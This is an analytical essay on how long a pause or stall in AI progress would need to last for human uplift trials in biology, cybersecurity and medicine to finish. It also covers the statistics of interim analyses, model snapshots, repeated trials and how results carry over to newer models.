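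The longest timetable comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast screening with and without AI. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, so the researchers had to wait up to two years after each woman's scan. Women entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The results came out in January 2026 and showed 12% fewer interval cancers with AI.

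Times in the table are in months unless marked otherwise. A stall counts as long enough if researchers can run the study and publish the main result before a better model replaces the one they tested. Except for the human baselines, the last column assumes that preparation is complete when the stall begins. Figures marked "est." are estimates, and the rest follow from published dates.

| Study | Preparation | Running | Reporting | Shortest useful stall |
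|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert planning trial at a desk (Anthropic) | 2 (est.) | 3 days | 1 (est.) | 1 (est.) |
| Agents attempting existing cyber challenges (RAND) | 1 (est.) | Under 1 (est.) | 2 (est.) | 3 |
| Novice wet-lab trial, 153 people (Active Site) | At least 10 (est.) | 1.9 | 5.9 | 8, or 4 with fast reporting (est.) |
| Cyber trial, 157 people (RAND) | 6 to 12 (est.) | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 8 to 9 |
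| Novice wet-lab trial, about 630 people | 6 (est.) | 9 (est.) | 4 (est.) | 13 (est.) |
| Fifty month-long human baselines | 5 (est.) | 5 (est.) | 2 (est.) | 12, including preparation (est.) |
| Expert teams in a laboratory | 12 to 24 (est.) | 9 to 12 (est.) | 6 to 12 (est.) | 15 to 24 (est.) |
| Follow-up of real outcomes (Swedish screening trial) | 12 (est.) | 44 | 13 | 57 |

### A few months

A stall of three or four months is enough only for trials that already have a design and ethics approval. A team starting from nothing would still be piloting its tasks when the next model arrived.

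Even a fully prepared wet-lab trial would have to report faster than Active Site did, which seems possible for the main result. Hong and colleagues had written their analysis code in advance, so they could have compared success rates almost as soon as they had the scores. Checking the result and getting it through a security review might take another two months. The detailed paper could follow later.

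Whether a study fits can also depend on the time of year. Active Site relied mostly on undergraduates over the summer, and few students could spend four hours in a laboratory every weekday during term. A team ready in September might have to wait until the following June or recruit other people, who might cost more.

Desk studies and agent tests would easily fit in a stall of a few months. Sperisen and colleagues published their retest with agents within three months. But these studies can nearly keep up with new models without a stall, so they shouldn't take priority during a short one.

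### About a year

With a year or slightly more, researchers could run the novice trial with about 630 people, the number needed to detect a doubling of the success rate. Running four eight-week cohorts one after another in the same laboratory would take about seven and a half months, or nine months with two weeks between cohorts to clean, restock and train the next group. Adding a second laboratory would halve this time.

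A year would also be enough for a set of month-long human baselines. The human times don't go out of date when a new model comes out, but if researchers write the tasks two years before a stall, agents may be able to do all of them by the time it starts. Much of the writing should therefore wait until the frontier is stable, which is why the table counts preparation as part of the stall. Little is lost if the stall ends early, because twenty finished tasks are still useful without the other thirty.

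### More than a year

Expert team studies need longer, mainly because nobody has yet run the simpler studies that should come first. Researchers would want to pilot the tasks with individual experts, then with one or two teams, before committing ten teams to months of work. The security review would also take longer than for novice studies. Even with the preparation done, fifteen months is probably optimistic.

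Studies that follow up real harms take longest because researchers can't speed up the outcomes. The Swedish researchers took 20 months to enrol their participants, waited two more years for the last women's outcomes, and published 13 months after that. While the follow-up was still under way, however, they reported how many cancers the screening itself had found.

The screening trial was easier in one respect than a study of chatbots would be. AI helped to read each woman's scan once, so a later version of the software could not change what she had received. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may switch to a new model during the follow-up. A study of loneliness or dependence would need the same model for the whole period of use. Such a study would take just over a year, with three months to recruit people, six months of use and four months to report. Studies of slower harms would need a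 pause or plateau of several years.

### When nobody knows how long the stall will last

Unless an agreed pause had a minimum length, researchers would have to guess when the stall would end. If the chance that the stall ends in any given month is *q*, the chance that it lasts at least *m* more months is

(1 − *q*)^*m*.

Suppose *q* is 10%. A four-month study then has a 66% chance of finishing in time, an eight-month study 43%, and a fourteen-month study 23%. A study as long as the 57-month Swedish trial would have about a one in 400 chance. The fourteen-month study can still be the best choice, but its result would have to be worth nearly three times as much as the four-month study's to justify the risk.

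If researchers wait three months to be sure that progress has stopped before they start a four-month study, they need the stall to last seven months in all, and their chance of finishing falls from 66% to 48%. Once a trial is ready, it would be better to start it at the first plausible sign of a stall. Even if the sign turns out to be wrong, researchers will still have a trial of a recent model.

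Researchers who have a snapshot of the model can still finish a trial after the stall ends, but the result will be less relevant. They should therefore plan the study to produce results worth publishing at several points.

### Why early looks at the results cause false alarms

The obvious way to do this is to analyse the results before the trial is complete, which statisticians call an interim analysis. But each additional analysis increases the probability of finding an impressive result by chance.

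Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials of an AI that has no effect. Each trial has four cohorts, and the researchers test for an effect at the usual 5% level after each one, stopping if they find it. About 50 trials will report a false effect after the first cohort, about 33 more after the second, 24 after the third and 19 after the fourth. In total, about 126 of the 1,000 trials will report a false effect, although each test has only a 5% error rate. The total is less than four times 50 because each analysis includes the data from earlier cohorts, so the four results tend to agree.

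Checking the data more often makes a false positive more likely. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a statistician, explained the problem to doctors in two pages. He showed that ten looks at the data raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. His remedy was to require stronger evidence at each look. With ten looks, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each one brings the overall rate back to 5%.

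The thresholds don't have to be equal. A method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. For four equally spaced looks, the two approaches give these thresholds:

| Analysis after | Equal thresholds | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cohort | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 cohorts | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 cohorts | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 4 cohorts | 1.8% | 4.3% |

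Equal thresholds make it easier to announce a large effect early, but O'Brien–Fleming thresholds suit a stall better because the early analyses use almost none of the 5% false-positive rate that the researchers allow. If a new model comes out after the second cohort, they can make the analysis at that point their final one and use nearly the full 5%. They would need to specify in the plan beforehand what kind of release ends the trial.

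Researchers don't need to know in advance when they will look at the data either. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced the alpha-spending function, a formula for how much of the 5% researchers may have used by the time a given share of the planned data is in. They can then look whenever it becomes necessary, such as when they have data from 30% or 55% of the participants.

Ending a trial because a new model has launched is different from ending it because the results look good. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft FDA guideline for drug trials, defines an adaptive design as one with planned changes based on the trial's own accumulating data, and excludes changes based entirely on outside information. A launch is outside information, so stopping for one reduces statistical power but doesn't add false positives, provided the interim results didn't influence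 the timing. A developer that saw bad results coming could bring a launch forward, so an independent committee should keep interim results confidential.

The draft guideline also has warnings that apply to AI trials. Stopping early for a positive result tends to exaggerate the effect, because trials stop when the data happen to be extreme. If researchers change the sample size according to the effect they see, such as by adding a fifth cohort because the first four looked promising, the false-positive rate can more than double unless their analysis allows for the change.

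Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, meaning it has little chance of finding anything. In a stall, this would free the laboratory to run a different study while there was still time.

### Cohorts in sequence and step-by-step outcomes

Interim analyses would have helped little in the Active Site trial as designed. All 153 people started together, so stopping halfway would have saved some laboratory time but wouldn't have reduced the number of participants. According to the FDA draft, adaptive designs may be a poor choice when participants join quickly relative to the time needed to measure the outcome.

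Adding cohorts in sequence protects a study against a stall that ends early. Each cohort should have its own control group and finish all its tasks before the next one starts. If the stall ends after the second cohort, the researchers have two complete small trials, whereas enrolling all 630 people gradually over nine months would leave many partway through when the new model arrived. Running four cohorts at once in four laboratories would be faster, and the best plan for a short stall if there were enough trained staff.

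Recording each step also means that a trial that ends early can still produce useful results. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues released the tasks at different times. If the trial had stopped after four weeks, it would probably have had very few results on the core sequence but plenty on the early steps.

Early steps also give more information per participant because more people succeed at them, a point Active Site makes about its own results. If AI doubles the odds of success, a trial needs about 400 people per group to detect the change when 6.6% of people succeed without AI, but only about 133 when 50% do.

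Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how far people progressed in each task. Depending on the task, the model gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. Most of the trial's milestones came late in the procedure, so they revealed little about people who had made a moderate start. A trial that might be cut short needs earlier milestones. Recording the date each person passes them also helps, because statisticians can then include people who had not finished when the trial stopped.

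Step-by-step results can mislead, however. In the DNA task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where it fell behind. If the trial had ended a little earlier, AI would have looked helpful even though it did not raise the final success rate. Researchers should publish results from early steps only as evidence about those steps, and keep final success as the main outcome if they have time to measure it.

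### What has to be ready before a stall

Approvals would be the hardest part to speed up. Active Site needed permission from an ethics committee and a separate biosafety committee. It also had to amend its protocol on the second day to lower the score needed to move on from the opening pipette test, because so few people were passing. A larger pilot would catch such problems. The protocol should also describe the AI as the best models available from named companies on the starting date, so that the study doesn't need a new approval with every release.

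One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested piloting studies with AI agents standing in for the participants. For cyber challenges, this could expose most faults in a few hours. In a wet-lab trial, it could test the instructions and the choice of materials but not the bench work.

The laboratory also has to be available. Active Site kept its two groups in separate rooms and ran morning and afternoon sessions to fit everyone in. A university might lend such a space for a summer but probably wouldn't clear one at a month's notice. Screening volunteers in advance would also save weeks, though many would no longer be free by the time a stall began.

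Agreements with developers should guarantee a fixed snapshot, enough computing power and the right to publish, as well as access to models without their biology filters. One interviewee in the Paskov study said that contracts can secure publishing rights, but Paskov and colleagues note that this may depend on who has more bargaining power. Researchers would have more bargaining power before a stall, when they aren't rushing to start.

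Companies and governments also have to prepare to act on the results. Righetti argues in his post for METR that developers should decide in advance which findings would trigger stronger safeguards, and build those safeguards before they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a trial's results come in during the last month of a stall and the company only then starts work on a filter, the next model may arrive before the filter is ready.

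### Are staff or money the main limit?

The Active Site trial shows why Righetti worries more about finding skilled operations staff than about money. Staff had to schedule 153 people across 39 sessions, keep the laboratory stocked and safe, and collect samples without revealing which group they came from. Few biologists or AI researchers have done this kind of work.

He also compares the $1.9 million cost with two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Models now beat most benchmarks within months, so a trial is not obviously worse value than a benchmark. He suggests that AI companies could fund trials jointly or government AI safety institutes could run them.

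His argument is convincing for novices. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $570,000, less than a third of the trial's cost. Much of the rest paid for things a second cohort could reuse, so that cohort should cost much less than the first.

Money is a bigger constraint on trials with experts. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first productivity study, the same number of hours would cost $3.4 million. One of the experts in the Paskov interviews had to study law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. A funder who wanted expert trials during a stall would need to set aside several times what Active Site spent, and would still need the operations staff.

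A chip shortage would probably free few of the people these studies need. Companies that launched fewer models would have less pre-release testing to do, so some of their evaluation staff could help design trials and analyse the results. Engineers who had lost their computing power could build cyber ranges or tools for searching transcripts. But neither group could easily run a laboratory, and the people who can are mostly in universities and biotechnology companies, which a chip shortage would hardly affect.

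The shortage could also cut funding. One of Active Site's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers. Those companies might give less if the shortage reduced their income, although firms that already owned many chips might profit from higher prices. If a conflict over Taiwan caused the shortage, governments would have more urgent uses for their money, and laboratory supplies might run short too. A trial that depended on donations agreed after the shortage began would be at risk.

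An agreed pause offers a better chance, because the companies and governments negotiating it could commit staff and money to evaluations in the same agreement. Even then, new operations teams would need time to learn. They would do best to start by repeating a novice trial that another team had already run.

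## Can results be carried over to newer models, so that no stall is needed?

Whether or not model progress paused, a team that repeated the novice trial regularly would have fairly recent evidence. A stall would keep better models from everyone who wants them, so it matters how much researchers could learn without one.

The case for doing without a stall begins with steady progress. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the latest models' skill at cyber tasks reflects long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025, when the best score on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified was about 60%. Researchers predicted 87% by early 2026, and the leading models came close. If capability is this predictable, a trial of last year's model plus a few quick tests should give a good estimate for this year's. Two trials a year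 would cost $3.8 million at the price of the first Active Site trial, and later ones should be cheaper. If a trial brought bad news about a model already on sale, the company could still tighten its safeguards.

Much of this is right. It depends most on two assumptions, that nothing important changes between trials and that companies can undo a release.

### What a snapshot preserves

Snapshots keep the treatment the same throughout a study, so researchers can pool cohorts recruited months apart and another team can repeat the work. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label every version and configuration. Developers could keep snapshots of sensitive models without releasing them to the public by letting researchers use them in a secure environment.

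The guarantee has to keep a model's filters, hidden instructions and tools fixed, as well as its weights. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results barely changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A change like that could make a chatbot much more helpful partway through a wet-lab trial.

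Even a perfect snapshot supports conclusions only about an old model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines, recommends fixing the model version but treats each study as evidence about one configuration, not AI in general. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. If the frontier time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 57-fold in 21 months. Guaranteed snapshots might lengthen this lag, because researchers would have less reason to hurry.

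An old snapshot is more useful as a second treatment group in a new trial. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with model A in 2025. In 2027, researchers recruit similar people and find that 16% succeed with A and 24% with a newer model, B. Six points of the increase would then be due to people using AI better, or to something else that changed around them, and eight points to the better model.

### Trials every six months

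In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running trials every six months, and more often over time, to check whether benchmarks still reflect what people can do. The benchmarks would then cover the models released between trials.

If trials ran every six months, their evidence would often be more than six months old. On Active Site's timetable, a result appears 7.8 months after the first laboratory session, and the next result replaces it six months later, when it is 13.8 months old. The table shows how far the frontier would move in that time and how much it would help to report results sooner.

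| Start to publication | Age of the latest result | Frontier growth if *T* = 3.6 months | Frontier growth if *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 months | 7.8 to 13.8 months | 4.5- to 14-fold | 2.2- to 3.9-fold |
| 4 months | 4 to 10 months | 2.2- to 6.9-fold | 1.5- to 2.7-fold |

Benchmarks can fill the gap only while models still have room to score higher on them. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model outscored every human expert on tests of expert-level biology knowledge. Its results on tasks for agents were strong but less conclusive. Once a model has outscored every expert on a test, that test is of little use for predicting what the next model will let a novice do.

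Extrapolating a trend also requires knowing how fast it is rising. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over six months, the first estimate implies that task length grows 1.7-fold, and the second implies 2.4-fold. The Frontier Model Forum can still be right that progress was smooth on the benchmark it chose.

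Smooth progress on each step of a task can also produce a sudden change in how often an agent completes the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like one of AISI's cyber ranges, and an agent has the same independent chance of completing each. At 90% per step, it finishes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% that rises to 19%, and at 99% to 72%. If trials ran every six months, one held when the agent was at 90% per step would be a poor guide to the next.

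Repeating trials also produces more false alarms. If AI had no effect, ten trials over five years, each tested at the usual 5% level, would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The 2026 guidelines set a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would cut that chance to about 5%. The stricter threshold would also require about 70% more participants, so detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 540 people per group instead of 317.

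### When a company cannot undo a release

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He does not apply this reasoning to cases where the stakes are intolerably high or to long gaps between trials.

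The extra harm from a late finding is roughly the added risk per month times the number of months until someone acts on it. For a closed model, that period ends when the company tightens its safeguards. For an open-weight model, it has no clear end because people keep their copies, so a trial would have to come before the release.

The whole industry still wouldn't have to stop, because one developer could hold back one open-weight model for the four to eight months that a well-prepared trial takes. This would be far less disruptive than a stall, but the developer would lose ground to competitors, and the delay would achieve little if one of them released an equivalent model in the meantime.

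Open-weight models can also make it harder in practice to reverse a closed release. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which several models were asked to research a method for breaking open human cells in patient samples, and a molecular biologist graded the reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 scored 75%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85%. One harmless question and one judge cannot establish how the models compare on dangerous work. But where open models give equally good help, tightening a closed model's filters removes little of the risk.

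### A trial that keeps recruiting

Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. It would recruit new participants as companies released new models. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a platform trial, to add and drop treatments while keeping a shared control group.

Suppose 12 people join a laboratory trial each week, half of them with AI, and each stays for eight weeks. About 96 people would be taking part at any time, fewer than in the Active Site trial. Over a year the trial would recruit 624 people, almost as many as the 634 needed to detect a doubling.

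But those participants would be spread across several models. If a better model arrived every two months, only about 52 people would start with each one. Detecting a 15-point rise would take about 64, even with a whole year's control group of 312. The trial would be better at estimating a trend across models than the uplift from any one of them. It could still detect a large jump fairly quickly if researchers kept assigning people to the new model. Enrolling 64 people at six a week would take 11 weeks, and the last of them would need another eight to finish, so the result could be ready about 19 weeks after the launch.

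Researchers would have to decide whether participants already in the laboratory should switch when a new model comes out. Active Site gave its whole AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. In a continuous trial, one person might get a new model in the first week and another in the last. It would be simpler for each participant to keep the model they started with, but this again requires snapshots.

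A continuous trial would be harder to staff, because a laboratory that now runs for one summer would need a permanent team and participants who are free during university terms. The half-yearly schedule looks more practical for wet-lab work, while a continuous trial would suit cyber or desk studies that participants can do from home.

### Phased releases and small repeated studies

One expert in the Paskov interviews suggested using staggered launches as natural experiments. These would take little extra effort to study, because companies often phase their releases anyway. If server capacity or geography determines who gets the model first, researchers can compare early and late users almost as if they had assigned users to the two groups at random.

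Researchers would compare the change in each group. Suppose reported fraud rises from 100 to 130 cases per million people in the region that gets a new model first, and from 90 to 105 in the region that gets it later. If both regions would otherwise have seen the same rise, the model accounts for 15 extra cases per million. The comparison fails if people in the second region find a way to use the model early, or if the company gives first access to its highest-paying customers, who probably have more practice with AI.

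The method works only for effects that appear before the second group gets access. A three-week gap might be long enough to show whether programmers finish work faster, but not whether novices can learn cell culture or whether users become lonely. The method also couldn't measure rare catastrophic misuse, because there would be no cases to count.

Small studies can compare the newest model with the previous one, so nobody has to give up AI, and they are cheap enough to repeat at each release. Fifty one-hour tasks at $150 an hour would cost $7,500 in pay for each group. If three successive models each made people 1.2 times as productive as the one before, multiplying the gains would give a total of 1.7. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which a large change goes unnoticed because each step is small. But errors also accumulate. If each study measures a gain to within a factor of 1.3,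 four studies linked together measure the total only to within a factor of about 1.7.

Such a chain also needs a first study with an AI-free group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study without one. Before launching Beam, the AI developer compared novices using it with novices using Kimi K3 on a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, scored against 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. The sample was small and included a large outlier, and Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But comparing two models can't measure how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. At most, the scores could show that both groups' plans were inadequate. Reflection's wet-lab trials for more capable models are in their early stages and could supply the missing comparison if they include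 an AI-free group.

### Bringing an old trial up to date

Researchers can run new models on old tasks if the tasks are done on a computer. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released over 18 months, on the same two cyber ranges, with no participants to recruit. RAND's retest with agents used challenges that people had already attempted, so the human results still served as a baseline.

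The method assumes that if an agent succeeds, a novice could too. Sperisen and colleagues state this assumption directly, saying the challenges are within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, though they acknowledge that some people may find installing it daunting. The method also assumes that the new models were not trained on solutions to the old tasks. Researchers can guard against leaked solutions by keeping some tasks unpublished. If the agent fails, a person working with it might still succeed, so a retest is better at overturning a reassuring result than at providing one.

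Laboratory tasks need a different method, because no agent can repeat eight weeks of a person's bench work. Researchers can put the participants' original questions to a new model, score its answers, and estimate how many more people would have succeeded with the better advice. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts provides most of what this requires. Rodriguez and colleagues began with a step that every participant had to get right, that a model should be able to advise on from text, and that they could check against laboratory notebooks. Rescoring is most reliable for steps like that, and much less reliable for questions such as why a dish of cells looks unhealthy, where the right answer may depend on something the participant never mentioned.

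The largest assumption is that people would use better advice as they used the old advice. Suppose a share *a* of participants got correct advice in the original trial, a share *a*′ would get it from the new model, and people who start with a correct plan succeed at rate *s*. If nobody succeeds with a wrong plan, the predicted success rate is

[*a* + *f*(*a*′ − *a*)] × *s*,

where *f* is the fraction of newly correct advice that people act on. With *a* at 50%, *a*′ at 90% and *s* at 40%, success rises from 20% to 36% if people follow all the new advice. If they follow half of it, success rises to 28%, and the predicted gain is only half as large.

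*f* is probably below 1, because the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the same chatbots working alone. The rate *s* may also be too high if the people who chose the right plan in the original trial were more capable than the rest.

Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. The transcripts contain only the questions people thought to ask a 2025 chatbot. A better model might ask for missing details or point out a mistake the user had missed, and people who trusted it more might consult it more often. Once the newer model gives a different answer, the rest of the old conversation no longer shows what the person would have asked. Researchers could have a model play the participant from that point on, but they would be assuming that it behaves like a novice.

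The next wet-lab trial could test the method. Before it begins, researchers would rescore the 2025 transcripts with the new trial's models and register a predicted success rate for each step. If the predicted gains were twice the real gains, *f* would be about one half, provided the new recruits resembled the old ones. A team could then apply that correction to models released before the trial after that. Until someone does this, rescoring is good evidence that particular mistakes have disappeared but weak evidence about how many more people would succeed.

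### What stays true after a stall ends

Some of what researchers learn during a stall will lose its value within months after models start improving again, while other findings will make later trials cheaper or easier to interpret.

| Finding | How long it stays useful | What would end its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift from one model | Until people widely use a clearly better one | A new release or a better scaffold |
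| Success rates without AI | Probably years for novices doing set tasks | Different recruits, or people losing practice at working unaided |
| Steps at which people fail | Longer for manual skills than for planning errors | Better advice, tools or automation |
| Relation between a benchmark and human performance | Until models reach the benchmark's ceiling | New ways of using AI |
| Methods and trained teams | As long as someone funds them | Staff leaving for other work |

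Success rates without AI are the clearest example. Hong and colleagues measured 5 successes among 76 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. A later team could still reuse those 76 people as its control group. To detect a 15-point rise, it would need only about 83 new participants, all with AI, instead of 162 in two new groups. But it could not reliably detect a rise of less than 8 points however many people it recruited, because the old control group would be too small.

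A large trial during a stall would give later studies a better baseline. With 317 people in the control group, the smallest detectable rise would fall to about 4 points. Later teams should still recruit a few people to work without AI each time, to check that the new volunteers and materials resemble the old ones.

Findings about bottlenecks may not all carry over to newer models. In 2025, many novices failed to choose the right pieces of DNA, but better advice could remove that obstacle in one model generation. Growing cells will still take time and steady hands. Researchers should therefore record both where people failed and why.

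Regular trials have an advantage over a stall for learning how a benchmark relates to human performance, because this requires models that differ. Learning would still be slow, since three years of half-yearly trials with one model each would give only six points. A correlation of 0.7 across six points has a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.96, which includes zero. It would help to test several models in each trial and to compare benchmark scores with success at individual steps.

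### Do reassuring results expire sooner than alarming ones?

If newer models are always at least as capable as older ones, a trial that finds danger in one model still applies to the next. But we can learn little about the next model from a trial that puts an upper limit on harm, because the next model may exceed that limit.

The record mostly supports the first half. Gupta and colleagues describe an early RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is almost no evidence about the models of late 2026. The reassuring findings of the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues held for less than a month after publication.

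But an upper limit can still be reassuring after a newer model is released if it is far enough below a worrying level. The Active Site trial's upper limit was a 2.6-fold increase in success on the core tasks with AI. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold increase with roughly a doubling of outbreak risk. Nobody has measured how fast uplift grows, but if, for illustration, it doubled every year, it would take at least 11 months to reach fivefold. Almost eight of those months had passed when the trial came out, so the reassurance would have lasted about three more. A larger trial with a lower upper limit would have provided reassurance for longer.

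Alarming results can become outdated too, because companies and defenders respond to them. Amazon found material uplift for radiological weapons in a controlled test before the model's release. Gupta and colleagues say the finding informed decisions about safeguards and deployment, and does not describe how the released model behaves. A cyber trial can find a serious danger that disappears when defenders repair the software. Some alarming results will also be wrong, particularly when small trials test many outcomes.

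Alarming results therefore carry over to newer models better than reassuring ones, but the difference is smaller for results about how much harm a model will cause in use than for results about what it can do. Adding a filter doesn't remove the ability of a model's weights to give dangerous help, and for open-weight models that ability is usually what matters, since users can remove the filter. For a closed model, both kinds of result need a date and a stated condition for repeating the test. A reassuring result might stand until a new model beats the tested one by a set margin on a benchmark where scores can still rise. An alarming result might stand until the company has tested its new safeguards with people trying to get past them.
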